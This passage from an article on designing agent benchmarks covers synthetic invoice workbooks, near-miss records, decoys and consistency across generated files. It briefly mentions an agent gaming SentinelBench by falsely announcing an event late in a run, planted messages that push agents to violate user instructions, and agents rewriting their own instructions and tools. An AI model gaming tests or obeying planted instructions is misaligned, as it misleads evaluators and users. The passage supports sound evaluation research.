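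Running the reference program on the finished database keeps the answer correct despite many mistakes in generating the data. Across the seven collections, Zhang and colleagues found that the simulation programs broke 12.7% of the required relationships between columns, rows or tables. The stored answers still match the data the programs produced.

They can't make bad data meaningful, though. In the logistics collection, every invoice charges 19% tax, but the tax rate column contains 0.19 on 450 invoices and 19.0 on the other 1,200. A program that averaged the column would return about 13.9, which is correct for the stored numbers but useless as a tax rate.

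The coffee-shop chain provides the clearest example of a shared misreading. A question asked for several figures as of August 21, 2026, including the number of customers with Bronze loyalty status. On August 26, a simulated event changed some customers' status and overwrote the old values. The candidate program counted the current values and got 880. Claude Opus 5.5, working as a test agent, made the same mistake in all 12 of its attempts. The debating agents found the change in the log and switched to a table of past values, which gave the correct count of 826. A builder who had tested the candidate only by comparing it with Opus would have missed the error, because their answers matched.

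This case affects how much weight to give the benchmark's headline audit. With direct access to the data files, Opus matched the reference output in 88.8% of attempts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 77.7%. Many of the failed attempts had the right numbers in a different format, such as customer names instead of IDs. Counting these as correct raised agreement to 94% for Opus and 90% for DeepSeek. On three tasks that every model failed, a manual review found that the model had calculated the correct answer in 53 of 54 failed attempts.

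Zhang and colleagues take this agreement as confirmation that the reference answers are correct. It is good evidence against random slips, because two systems are unlikely to make the same arithmetic error by chance, but weaker evidence against misreadings, which models may share. The 90 to 94% figure is not an estimate of how many answers are right, since the researchers attribute the remaining disagreements to the agents. The format failures also show that a benchmark with the right answer can still break the fourth condition by rejecting other correct ways to present it.

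### MANTRA: two versions of the same rules

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a second source of evidence that doesn't require a log. The benchmark tests whether agents follow written procedures when they call software functions, such as those for checking stock or creating a purchase order. A language model reads part of a manual and writes a scenario with a set of checks on the agent's calls. Separately, a model turns the same part of the manual into formal rules for when each function is allowed and what it changes.

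Z3, a program that solves logic problems, then compares the two. It looks for sequences of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the rules disagree:

- A sequence that passes the checks but breaks the rules suggests that the checks are too weak or the rules too strict.
- A sequence that obeys the rules and fails only one check suggests that this check is too strict or the rules too weak.

In one scenario, an employee needed a monitor that was in stock. The checks required the agent to look up the stock and assign a warehouse worker, but in no particular order. Z3 produced a sequence that assigned the worker first. The rules forbade this, so the system added a check on the order. A language model decides whether to repair the rules or the checks, and the process runs for at most five rounds.

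The system generated 703 candidate tasks in six domains, including airline service, retail and cabin safety. Automatic validation reduced these to 297, and manual inspection to 285, about 41% of the original number. The share that remained ranged from 26% for cabin safety, which had by far the longest manual, to 71% for airline service. Not all the rejected tasks were wrong. Some had disagreements that the system did not resolve in five rounds, and the researchers discarded those instead of repairing them by hand.

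Anand and colleagues inspected every task that passed and found none in which the checks and the rules contained the same invented claim. This is encouraging, particularly because GPT-5.4 wrote both. But both also came from the same extract of the manual, so they could both be missing anything the extract left out.

In one task about a patient with diabetes, the extract recommended insulin or a food high in glucose and gave cookies as an example, so the check accepted only cookies. Another part of the manual listed cake, yogurt, corn and several other suitable foods. Z3 could not find this error, because nothing in the extract contradicted the check. The inspection also found checks that required a city's name where the booking function expected an airport code, and checks that would have rejected "United Kingdom" in place of "UK" in an address.

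A builder could adapt the method to the invoice task. One model would write the workbook and its total. A second model, from a different developer if possible, would receive only the instruction and the finished workbook, not the first model's explanation of the task, and would write its own code to calculate the total. If the totals differed, either a model made a mistake or the instruction was ambiguous.

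### WindowsWorld: checks without the number

Li and colleagues avoid contradictory answers in WindowsWorld by keeping values out of the checks unless the instruction gives them. For a calculation, they recommend "Average calculated" in their prompt and forbid "Average is 85000". For the invoice task, the check would be that H1 contains the total of the matching invoices, without the amount.

The rule makes sense at that stage because the model writes the checks before the files exist, so any number would be a guess. A check that gives no amount can't contradict the workbook that a later step produces. The rule also works well for requirements that don't depend on a calculated value, such as "the file has been saved".

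For calculated values, however, the rule moves the problem to the model judge. One WindowsWorld task asks the agent to open iris.csv, compute the average of a column of flower measurements and save the result in a text file. A judge that receives only "average calculated" has to work out the average from screenshots, which may show only part of the table, or accept the agent's number, in which case any plausible average passes. The files and the instruction still determine one correct value, but nobody has calculated it, so the fourth condition fails because the check allows false positives.

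The reported tests of the judge don't show how often this happens. Li and colleagues compared the judge with two human graders. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.87 for 518 intermediate checks and 0.83 for final results. But the graders used the same checks as the judge, so high agreement shows only that the judge applies a check much as a person would. It doesn't show that the check can detect a wrong average. Most of the disagreements that the researchers describe involved windows that hid the relevant part of the screen.

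*Agent World Model in the Wild*, by contrast, checks that the messages an agent has to send contain the specific amounts and dates that the task asks for. WindowsWorld could do the same without making its generator guess the values. The first version of a check could leave the value blank, and code could calculate it from iris.csv or invoices.xlsx once the file was complete. The judge would then have a number to compare with the agent's answer.

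## Matching and non-matching records

In WindowsWorld, the prompt for writing spreadsheets requires both matching and non-matching records. In the invoice task, if every row in the workbook were an unpaid March 2026 invoice for over $1,000, an agent could ignore the conditions, add up the whole Amount column and still get the right total. One non-matching invoice would make that shortcut fail. But Li and colleagues don't specify which conditions the non-matching rows should fail, so a workbook can meet their requirement and still leave several ordinary mistakes undetectable.

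### A workbook of 20 invoices

The instruction sets three conditions: the invoice is unpaid, it is for more than $1,000, and its date falls in March 2026. The workbook below has three matching records, five near-miss records and 12 rows that fail at least two conditions. The agent would not see the last column, and the rows in a real workbook would be in mixed order.

| Row | Amount ($) | Issued | Status | Fails |
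|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 2026-03-04 | Unpaid | nothing |
| 2 | 1,850 | 2026-03-17 | Unpaid | nothing |
| 3 | 2,450 | 2026-03-31 | Unpaid | nothing |
| 4 | 3,100 | 2026-03-11 | Paid | status |
| 5 | 1,600 | 2026-04-01 | Unpaid | date (month) |
| 6 | 1,400 | 2025-03-12 | Unpaid | date (year) |
| 7 | 700 | 2026-03-09 | Unpaid | amount |
| 8 | 1,000 | 2026-03-24 | Unpaid | amount (exactly $1,000) |
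| 9 | 2,300 | 2026-02-10 | Paid | status, date |
| 10 | 450 | 2026-03-05 | Paid | status, amount |
| 11 | 620 | 2026-04-14 | Unpaid | amount, date |
| 12 | 880 | 2026-01-22 | Paid | all three |
| 13 | 5,200 | 2025-11-03 | Paid | status, date |
| 14 | 310 | 2025-03-18 | Unpaid | amount, date |
| 15 | 940 | 2026-03-27 | Paid | status, amount |
| 16 | 1,750 | 2025-03-09 | Paid | status, date |
| 17 | 275 | 2026-02-25 | Unpaid | amount, date |
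| 18 | 150 | 2025-12-12 | Paid | all three |
| 19 | 1,320 | 2026-04-02 | Paid | status, date |
| 20 | 990 | 2026-01-08 | Unpaid | amount, date |

The correct total is 1,200 + 1,850 + 2,450 = 5,500. An agent that overlooks or misreads part of the instruction gets something else:

| Procedure | Rows added by mistake | Total | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | none | 5,500 | 1,833.33 | 2,450 |
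| Ignores payment status | 4 | 8,600 | 2,150 | 3,100 |
| Ignores the date | 5 and 6 | 8,500 | 1,700 | 2,450 |
| Ignores the year | 6 | 6,900 | 1,725 | 2,450 |
| Ignores the month | 5 | 7,100 | 1,775 | 2,450 |
| Ignores the amount | 7 and 8 | 7,200 | 1,440 | 2,450 |
| Reads "over" as "at least" | 8 | 6,500 | 1,625 | 2,450 |

The totals all differ, so the tester can also get a good idea of what went wrong from a wrong number in H1. A builder can use the same numbers later to test the checker.

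Without the five near misses, the workbook still has 15 rows, three matching and 12 non-matching, so it meets WindowsWorld's requirement and its recommended size of 15 to 25 rows. But all six wrong procedures then give the correct answer, 5,500. For example, an agent that ignores the Status column gets full marks, because every paid invoice also has the wrong date or too small an amount. The result is the same if the workbook contains only the three matches, or the matches plus rows that fail all three conditions, such as rows 12 and 18.

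### When a file exposes a mistake

A file exposes a wrong procedure only if the wrong procedure and the correct one give different answers on it. If *p* is the correct procedure, *q* a wrong one and *F* the file, the requirement is

*p*(*F*) ≠ *q*(*F*)

When an instruction joins *k* conditions with "and", an agent that ignores one of them selects every row that meets the other *k* − 1. These rows are the matching records plus the near misses that fail only the ignored condition. Each near miss adds the amount in its row to the total, but if there are none, the selection doesn't change and nobody can detect the mistake.

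An agent that ignores several conditions wrongly includes the near miss for each one. One near miss per condition is therefore enough to expose all 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 ways of ignoring one or more of the *k* conditions, as long as the task adds up positive amounts. The invoice task has three conditions, so three near misses expose all seven mistakes. The workbook has five because an agent can get the month and the year in "March 2026" wrong separately, and because "over" and "at least" differ only for an invoice of exactly $1,000.

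Credit notes, which record money owed to a customer as a negative amount, can break the rule. If the workbook also had unpaid March credit notes for −$700 and −$1,000, an agent that ignored the amount condition would add rows 7 and 8, subtract the same sum when it included the credit notes, and still get 5,500.

Whether a test file exposes an agent that leaves out matching records depends on where the matches are, not on the near misses. Row 3 has the date March 31, so an agent that ends the month a day early leaves it out and gets 3,050. If all three matches were at the top of a long sheet, an agent could read only the first screen and still get the right answer. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), a benchmark of agents working with large amounts of information, describes an agent that stopped early when asked to list every product in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the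 first 100 products, found none that qualified and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. The error was detectable because the qualifying products came later in the catalogue.

Whether a near miss works also depends on the question. Suppose the task asked for the average instead of the total, and the paid invoice in row 4 were for $1,833 instead of $3,100. An agent that ignored payment status would get an average of $1,833.25 instead of $1,833.33, and a checker that rounds to the nearest dollar would accept that answer. The average doesn't change at all when the extra rows have the same average as the matches.

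Asking for the largest matching invoice is an even weaker test. Of the five near misses, only row 4 is larger than $2,450, so five of the six wrong procedures give the right answer. The builder could expose all six only by making every near miss larger than every match, which is impossible for the two that fail the amount condition. Asking for a count would expose all six, but four of them would give the same wrong answer, 4.

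Even with a total, an agent can select the wrong invoices and still get the right answer. Among the first eight rows, one other selection adds up to $5,500: the paid invoice, the one from 2025 and the one for exactly $1,000. No plausible misreading would lead an agent to pick those three, but such coincidences are more likely with round numbers than with amounts like $1,237.46. Asking for the invoice numbers as well as the total largely removes the problem.

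### The same idea in software and databases

Software engineers have used this reasoning since the 1970s in *mutation testing*. They make a small deliberate change to a program, such as replacing ">" with "≥", and run the program's tests on the altered version. If every test passes, the tests cannot catch that mistake. In the workbook, row 8 is the test case that catches the change from ">" to "≥".

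When a system turns a question into an SQL database query, researchers often grade the query by running it on a test database and comparing the result with that of a correct query, so a wrong query can pass by luck. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020) measured how often this happens. The researchers took the correct queries in Spider, a widely used collection, and generated an average of 94 slightly altered versions of each. A single database failed to expose 5% of the altered queries, or nearly five for each correct query. A set of 1,000 randomly generated databases exposed more than 99%, with no further improvement after about 600. The researchers also examined 100 queries written by models and found that their selected set of test databases had judged every one correctly.

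A builder of computer-use tasks usually can't copy this solution. A tester can rerun a query on as many databases as necessary, but the invoice agent leaves one number in one workbook, which it may have produced through a series of clicks. Unless the agent entered a formula, the tester has nothing to run on a second file. The single workbook therefore has to separate the right procedure from all the likely wrong ones, so the builder has good reason to choose its rows carefully.

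### Why builders have to plant the rows

A randomly filled workbook will rarely do this and, as in the earlier template example, often has no matching record. Suppose all the dates are in 2026 and each row independently has a 1 in 2 chance of being unpaid, 1 in 2 of being over $1,000 and 1 in 12 of falling in March. Each row then has a 1 in 48 chance of matching, and about 66% of 20-row workbooks contain no match.

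A paid March invoice over $1,000 and an unpaid March invoice for $1,000 or less are both near misses, and each is as rare as a match, at 1 in 48 rows. Near misses on the date are more common, at 11 in 48, because 11 of the 12 months are wrong. A workbook of 20 random rows has about a 3.6% chance of including at least one match and at least one near miss on each condition. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 194 rows, and even then the workbook would have no invoice from March 2025 and probably none for exactly $1,000.

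The generator should therefore include near misses as well as matches. The code that calculates the total from the finished sheet can also count the near misses for each condition and reject the workbook if any condition has none.

These probabilities don't apply directly to WindowsWorld, because its language model writes rows to suit the instruction instead of drawing them at random. A capable model may include a paid March invoice without being told to. Still, it would take almost no effort to add a line to the prompt requesting, for each condition, at least one row that fails only that condition.

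### Ties, duplicates, stray spaces and empty answers

Some records are hard to classify as matching or non-matching, or make the answer itself uncertain.

Ties don't affect the invoice total, but they affect a question such as "Which customer has the largest unpaid March invoice?" If two customers each have one for $2,450, either name is defensible. Builders sometimes create ties on purpose. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a case in which the agent's final answer was contradicted by decoys with the same rating that were visible on the page at the time. The researchers blame the agent for not checking the page after it had acted, which is fair if the instruction specifies how to handle equal ratings, but otherwise the tie is a fault in the task.

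Duplicates raise a similar question. If row 1 appears twice with the same invoice number, the total is 5,500 or 6,700, depending on whether the second row is a copying error. The instruction has to specify which total is right, for example by asking the agent to count each invoice number once. Two matching invoices with the same customer and amount but different invoice numbers are separate invoices, and including them in the file reveals whether an agent removes duplicates by comparing only names and amounts.

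A stray space is harder to notice. Suppose the status in row 2 is "Unpaid " with a space at the end. A person would include the invoice because it looks like the other unpaid ones on the screen, but a formula that matches only "Unpaid" leaves it out and gives 3,650. Real ledgers contain such spaces, so including one can be a reasonable test of how careful an agent is, but only if the stored answer is 5,500. A builder who calculates the answer with the same formula will store 3,650 and fail every agent that reads the screen correctly. Removing extra spaces before the calculation prevents this.

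If no invoice matches, the correct total is zero. Near misses still show when an agent ignores a condition. For example, if rows 1 to 3 are removed, an agent that overlooks payment status gets 3,100. But many mistakes also produce zero, including a misspelled filter, a column of dates stored as text and a formula that points to an empty range. If the checker treats an empty H1 as zero, an agent that does nothing also passes.

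Database researchers had the same problem. *Searching for Better Database Queries in the Outputs of Semantic Parsers* (2022) reports that many queries returned nothing, or zero, on existing test databases. If the correct query returns nothing on all of them, the tests can't distinguish it from a meaningless query that also returns nothing. The researchers generated new databases for each correct query and tried to make sure that at least one gave a non-empty result. They also limited the number of rows, which helped cut the average running time to a fiftieth. Small files with well-chosen rows can therefore be better tests than large ones.

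Some tasks should have no match, because otherwise an agent can score well by always claiming to have found one. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can watch a website and respond when something happens, such as a share price reaching $500. In the simplest tasks, the agent succeeds if it stops watching after the event. An agent could therefore wait until nine and a half minutes into a ten-minute simulation, announce that the event had occurred, and usually be right. To discourage this, the researchers included 20 tasks, out of 100, in which the event never happens. The agent passes these only if it is still watching or working when the simulation ends.

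### Filler that matches by accident

SentinelBench has another example of filler that interfered with an answer. Its tasks take place in ten imitation web applications that replay scripted emails, messages and other events, most of which are background. One task asked the agent to alert the user if any instant message mentioned failures in a site's payment-processing system, but some of the background messages were about problems on the site's checkout page.

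Those messages were supposed to be unrelated, but a checkout page can fail because the payment system behind it is down, so an agent that raised the alarm had a sensible reason. Maldaner and colleagues decided that resolving this ambiguity was outside the benchmark's purpose, and replaced the messages with others from their collection. The task had already passed automatic checks. The researchers found problems like this by reading the instructions, attempting most tasks themselves and studying records of agents' runs.

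The checkout messages failed the condition only under one reading of "payment-processing system", whereas a good near miss fails clearly. A paid invoice, for example, clearly fails the condition "unpaid", however closely it resembles a match in other ways. In the invoice workbook, a March invoice for $1,300 with the status "Disputed" or "Part paid" would be ambiguous in the same way as the messages. A builder can make non-matching records as similar to the matches as they like, provided that careful readers would agree on which condition each one fails.

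Added material can also accidentally meet a task's requirements before the agent starts. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) plants hazards in agents' working environments, such as a message asking the agent to do something that violates the user's instruction. The researchers checked that the requirements were still unmet at the start of all 3,678 altered tasks. They also checked each planted message against the running environment. If a message mentioned a group of people, for instance, the agent had to be able to look that group up.

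### Adding filler after the answers are fixed

Code can recalculate an invoice total whenever someone adds a row, but it can't recalculate the answer to a question about a collection of emails, such as "Who owns the dashboard rollout?" *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes the answers first and requires that later additions not change them.

The system simulates a workplace project lasting several months. A language model plans the project, writes a structured diary of each day's work, and then writes questions and answers based on the diaries. It writes the emails only after the answers are final, and the emails may add detail but must not change an answer. The agents see the emails but not the diaries. The four collections have between 127 and 181 emails and 22 to 28 questions each.

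The system then adds three types of distractor:

- Routine messages have nothing to do with the project, such as out-of-office replies, maintenance notices and invitations to social events.
- Correction chains are email threads in which someone makes a mistake and a later message corrects it, so that the thread ends with the right information.
- Messages from a fictional second team use similar vocabulary. That team might discuss "Dashboard 2.0" while the question concerns the "Reporting Dashboard".

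A language model compares each correction chain and each message from the second team with the original answer, and the system keeps only those that would not change that answer. The system approves routine messages automatically, on the grounds that they make no factual claims about the project's outcomes.

Adding distractors last keeps them from influencing how the model writes an answer, but a new email can still make an old answer wrong. Sutradhar and colleagues write that this order preserves the answers by construction, but it also takes the comparison step, which depends on a model detecting the conflict. Automatic approval is also riskier than it seems. For example, one type of question asks what an employee should focus on today, and the answer could reasonably change if the colleague they were supposed to meet sends an out-of-office reply or a notice says a server will be down.

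In the equivalent procedure for the invoice workbook, the builder calculates the total, adds filler, recalculates the total and rejects the filler if the total has changed. This catches filler that matches by accident, but it misses an ambiguous status if the code happens to classify it as the builder intended.

### Decoys of several kinds

*Decoys* are records or files that a builder adds because an agent might mistake them for the right ones. They can mislead in different ways. *MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well agents retain information during long tasks, uses four kinds in its research questions. The table adds an invoice equivalent for each.

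| Kind of decoy in MemGym | Purpose | Invoice equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Other documents from the searches that produced the right facts | Recognising the topic is not enough | A list of the company's own unpaid bills |
| A true fact with one name or other detail changed | Matching the wording is not enough | A paid March invoice for $3,100 |
| A false claim about the right subject | Taking the majority view of the documents is not enough | An old copy of the workbook that marks row 2 as paid |
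| Large amounts of academic-style text | The agent has to cope with volume | Two thousand invoices from other years |

The old workbook poses the greatest risk to consistency of these because it gives a different total. The task therefore needs a way to tell which copy counts, such as a date or a folder called "Archive". The correction chains in WinSyn solve this problem within the thread, because the last message is the one that counts. *AutoGym* (2026), which generates practice environments for agents, has a similar example in a single sheet, where a "Draft" column with last month's figures is next to the current "Final" column. It sets a budget for the number and type of such distractors in each task. A higher budget is meant to add more ways to go wrong without blocking the correct solution.

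Whole files can be near misses too. In *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks*, Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to find the three datasets it needed to build a prediction model. They added decoys that resembled the right data but had one disqualifying fault. One contained customer profiles but not the events and product catalogue the model needed. Another was labelled as six months of data but held only two weeks. An agent can detect the mislabelled file by checking its dates, so the false label makes the task harder but not unfair.

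Decoys can also reveal the answer. In a separate part of MemGym, agents answer questions about software bugs using facts from earlier debugging work. Xu and colleagues tested 7,690 draft questions and rejected 21.4% solely because an agent could answer them from the distracting material, without the facts it was supposed to remember. Another 8.4% had that fault and also revealed the answer in the question. A builder could run a similar check on the invoice task by deleting the three matching rows and asking an agent for the original total. If it still answers 5,500, something else in the workbook contains the number, perhaps a leftover summary sheet.

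### What decoys and filler do to scores

The best direct evidence comes from *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of 200 tasks reconstructed from real users' sessions on the agent platform DuMate. The researchers added backups, outdated versions, duplicates, corrupted content and files with conflicting values to the agents' folders. At the highest setting, they created decoys for every file, up to ten files per task. They tested five agent systems, all using Claude Opus 4.8. The worst-affected system's score fell by 20.08 percentage points, while DuMate's fell by 1.67.

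Some of the decline may come from the tasks themselves, since a conflicting file can leave it unclear which version is right. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because DuMate scored 83.8% with the added files and 85.5% without them, so most of the tasks must have remained solvable. But the tasks came from the DuMate platform, so its small loss may not be typical of what a good agent can achieve elsewhere.

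Volume alone makes a large difference to how many tasks an agent completes. LOCA-bench keeps each task the same while increasing the amount an agent has to read from about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) to 256,000. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, completed 96.0% of the tasks at the smallest size and 14.7% at the largest. GPT-5.2 fell from 72.0% to 21.3%. Ambiguous instructions are unlikely to explain the drop, because Opus completed nearly all of the smallest versions with the same instructions.

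The effect of volume depends on how the agent works. In a test at 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2's score rose from 38.7% to 49.3% when Zeng and colleagues let it write programs to fetch and filter the data instead of reading every result itself. Similarly, two thousand irrelevant invoices seriously hinder an agent that scrolls through the sheet but barely affect one that enters a formula, although the paid March invoice is equally misleading to both.

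### A reading of 1.61 that became 2.46

Non-matching records can also expose mistakes unrelated to the conditions. In one LOCA-bench task, an agent had to list the factory sensor readings from a one-hour period that fell outside their normal range. At 12:30, machine M006 had a vibration reading of 1.61. The normal range was 0.5 to 2.0, so the reading didn't belong on the list.

The agent retrieved the correct value. It then wrote a Python program to compare the readings with their ranges, but entered the wrong value, 2.46, for M006 when it copied the data in. The program applied the conditions correctly to this wrong value and reported a normal reading as an anomaly. The checker compared the list of anomalies with the correct one and found an extra row.

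If the database had contained only abnormal readings, the agent could have copied one wrongly and still listed the right machines. A checker that also compared the values would have caught the error, but one that compared only machine names or counted rows would not. With the normal reading included, even those simpler checks could detect the error.

It did so partly by luck. If the agent had written 1.91 instead of 2.46, the reading would have stayed within its range and the list would have been correct. Small errors like this are more likely to change whether a record matches when the record is close to a limit. An agent that reads an unpaid March invoice for $990 as $11 higher would wrongly count it as a match, but it would have to misread a $700 invoice by much more to do the same.

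## Keeping many files in agreement and realistic

Most office work involves more than one file. Suppose the invoice task becomes:

> In invoices.xlsx, find the largest unpaid invoice over $1,000 dated March 2026. Reply to that client's latest email with the amount, and add a reminder to my calendar for the day payment is due.

The test machine now also needs an inbox containing the client's email, a calendar, and a list of clients with their contacts, currencies and payment terms. The right invoice in the 20-row workbook is the one for $2,450 issued on March 31. Suppose it belongs to Harrow Ltd, which also owes $1,200 for the invoice in row 1 and has 30 days to pay each invoice. The agent should reply with $2,450 and put the reminder on Thursday, April 30.

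### How the files drift apart

A language model doesn't know what it wrote in an earlier call unless the new prompt includes it. If a builder requests the four files in four separate calls and supplies only the instruction each time, the model has to invent Harrow again in each one. The results might differ like this:

| Fact | Invoice workbook | Another file | Problem for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
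| Name | Harrow Ltd | Harrow Logistics in the client list | They may be two companies |
| Date | Issued March 31 | "Your invoice of April 2" in the email | Payment is due on April 30 or May 2 |
| Currency | $2,450 | Euros in the client list | The amount may need converting |
| Total | $3,650 owed by Harrow | "The $4,100 we still owe" in the email | An invoice seems to be missing |

Each file is believable by itself, so someone who inspects them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

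Builders can reduce inconsistencies between files by generating them in order and consulting the earlier files when creating later ones. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark with simulated phone apps, retrieves all the stored contacts before a model writes any emails, so that the people in the emails also exist in the contacts app. Its developers say they don't yet check whether message times fit the calendar or whether a photo mentioned in a message exists.

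Showing a model its earlier documents can also spread a mistake. In *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026), which simulates a company's records, a Python program decides what happens and logs it, and a language model only turns the logged facts into tickets, emails and reports. Flynt compared this method with chained model calls on ten simulated incidents. On a scale from 0 to 1, text written from the logged facts scored 0.46 higher for agreement with the true events. The chained calls tended to repeat an invented fact from one document to the next. In the invoice task, an invented due date of May 2 could spread from the email to the calendar in the same way, and the two files would agree with each other but contradict the workbook.

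Ten incidents are a small sample, but the size of the difference is a good reason to keep the facts outside the generated text. As Flynt argues, the log stays correct even when the model leaves out or changes a fact. But the agent reads the email, so the builder still has to compare the finished text with the log.

### SEABENCH: the same facts in every prompt

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents become less safe when they rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools. The agents work for a fictional user called Alice, whose email, calendar, finances, health records and other data fill 89 JSON files with 2,220 records. The system creates the files as follows:

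1. A schema fixes each file's path, the period it covers, how sensitive it is and how many records it needs. A snapshot of the current state has 6 records, and an 84-month archive has 60.
2. The language model Kimi K2.5 writes one file per call. Each prompt names Alice as the user, lists any starting files that are already available, and gives date ranges taken from the calendar and banking records.
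3. The prompt tells the model to keep the user's name, contact details, city, employer and close contacts the same in every file. It also bans obvious placeholders, such as "John Doe", 555 phone numbers and IDs like 12345, and any label that would reveal the data as synthetic.
4. Code checks the structure, record count, identifiers and date fields, and looks for passwords in files that shouldn't contain them.
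5. If a file fails, the model receives the error message and writes the whole file again. It gets up to three attempts.
6. When the environment is complete, the system runs the same checks on it once more.

Working on one file at a time lets the system replace a bad file without changing the others. But the final check mostly repeats tests that each file has already passed, and Das and colleagues don't describe any comparison of facts across files. The date ranges also do little to keep the files in agreement, because a model can't infer from a calendar's January-to-June range that Alice has a meeting at 10:00 on Thursday.

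Contradictory records could affect the results because the benchmark counts unsupported claims as safety failures. An agent that accurately reports one file might appear to have invented a fact if the judge relies on another file that contradicts it. The design limits this problem by pairing each self-modifying agent with an unmodified one that uses the same files, so a bad record should affect both.

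For the invoice task, the shared context could be more specific:

```json
{
  "today": "2026-04-07",
  "client": {"name": "Harrow Ltd", "contact": "Dana Reeve",
             "currency": "USD", "days_to_pay": 30},
  "invoices": [
    {"amount": 1200, "issued": "2026-03-04", "due": "2026-04-03"},
    {"amount": 2450, "issued": "2026-03-31", "due": "2026-04-30"}
  ],
  "total_owed": 3650
}
```

Code should calculate the due dates and the total, so that the model only has to copy them. The builder can then check every finished file against this sheet. Without the sheet, the builder would have to compare every pair of files for a full check, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* files. For the 89 files in SEABENCH, that is 3,916 comparisons instead of 89.

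### Mistakes and planned conflicts

Some tasks deliberately include a contradiction for the agent to resolve. Suppose the client list names Dana Reeve as Harrow's contact, but in a later email Harrow announces that Sam Okafor has taken over its accounts. The agent should write to Okafor. If the model had instead invented a second name by mistake while writing the email, the files would also disagree, but nothing in them would show which name to use.

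*CLASHarness* (2026) generates conflicts like this on purpose. Other agents make competing claims about a shared workspace, and the tested agent's instruction mentions the conflict but not which claim is right. The agent has to find the evidence in files, messages and images and act on it, for example by reversing a change. The builder stores the correct resolution separately.

Real office workers rarely get such a warning. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) deliberately uses conflicting or missing evidence as a source of difficulty in its 50 office tasks. A hard task may require the agent to preserve a conflict it cannot resolve instead of choosing a value. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) includes obsolete drafts and series of files such as report_v1, report_reviewed and report_final. Experts in each field review whether the files are plausible and fit together, which is difficult unless they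 know which files are supposed to disagree.

For each planned conflict, a builder therefore needs to record:

- the files and the exact values that disagree
- which value counts, or that the agent should report the conflict
- the evidence that lets the agent decide, such as the date of Harrow's email
- what the agent should do as a result

A program can then compare the files with the shared facts, allow the differences on this list and treat any others as mistakes. The agent must not see the list. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* keeps its reference answers and expected results out of the workspace until the agent has finished.

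In one SEABENCH run, an agent preparing a benefits summary noted discrepancies between the user's insurance cards and enrolment records. These might be an error in the files, a planned detail or the agent's own misreading. A list of planned conflicts would show whether they were planned.

### One added invoice, two tasks

WindowsWorld reduces contradictions by creating common files for tasks that share a persona, based on what those tasks need. Li and colleagues call this step "Smart File Merging". An accountant persona, for example, has one invoice workbook instead of several that disagree, but changing that workbook for one task can alter the answer to another.

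Suppose a second task asks the agent to list the unpaid invoices from Orrin Foods. The 20-row workbook has none, so the generator adds one:

| Row | Customer | Amount ($) | Issued | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Orrin Foods | 1,400 | 2026-03-20 | Unpaid |

The second task now works. But the new invoice also meets all three conditions of the original task, so the correct total rises from $5,500 to $6,900. If the builder doesn't update the stored total, every agent that follows the instruction will fail. A tester might also wrongly conclude that these agents ignored the year, because that mistake gives a total of $6,900 in the original workbook. Checking the email task won't help the builder find the problem, because the largest matching invoice is still $2,450.

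Li and colleagues don't describe recalculating answers after a merge. Their checks generally leave out calculated values, so there may be no stored total to become outdated, but the right action can still change. If a task asks the agent to email a manager when the March total exceeds $6,000, the added invoice means the agent should now send an email instead of doing nothing.

A builder can prevent this by recording which tasks use each file and recalculating all their answers after every change. Answers that depend on text need a different record. WinSyn, by Sutradhar and colleagues, links each question to the sentences in the diaries and emails that support its answer. A builder could use such links to find the answers that an edited email might affect.

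### Exact answers and realistic documents

The easiest way to keep documents exact is to generate them with code. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which tests AI on the paperwork of regulated firms, does this for four of its six kinds of task. A script starts with the correct values and generates the documents from them, so nobody has to extract the answers afterwards. It uses a fixed *seed*, a starting number that makes a random generator produce the same results every time. However, the documents are cleaner than real ones, with no scanning faults, disrupted tables or inconsistent drafting, so scores on them are likely to be higher than on real paperwork.

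The Era by Eon benchmark tries to combine exact answers with realistic data. Gruenbaum and colleagues at the company Eon start with an industry, a company size, a business model, a list of applications and a seed. Code uses these to create an *entity graph*, a single store of facts about a fictional company's employees, customers, sales, support tickets and calls. Simulated versions of 66 products, including Salesforce and Slack, each show the part of the graph that the real product would hold. A sales call may appear in two simulated products in different formats, but the participants and time match because both copies come from the same stored event.

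The company also has internal databases. A language model designs their tables from a list of business questions and plans the contents of each column. Code then creates the records, copying shared names, dates and amounts from the graph. It deliberately adds some inconsistent capitals and placeholder text, but doesn't change shared identifiers and values. A check then rejects the database if any copied value differs from its source. The code calculates the answers last, from the finished records that the agent can access.

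Generated data can also change when someone edits the generator. An ordinary random number generator supplies numbers in a fixed order, so using one extra number for an employee would change every customer and ticket created afterwards. In *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues (2026) avoid this by giving each of their data generator's 21 parts its own sequence of numbers. They also derive many values from a key that combines the value's purpose, the company's seed and the record it belongs to. With this method, a builder could add row 21 to the invoice workbook without changing rows 1 to 20, although the total would still need recalculating.

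### What Eon's realism score measures

Eon scores the entity graph from 0 to 100 on five aspects of realism:

- the values in each field, such as whether urgent tickets are rare
- relationships between fields, such as whether larger customers open more tickets
- timing, including working hours and busy periods at the end of each quarter
- how unevenly activity is spread among customers
- the variety and coherence of the text

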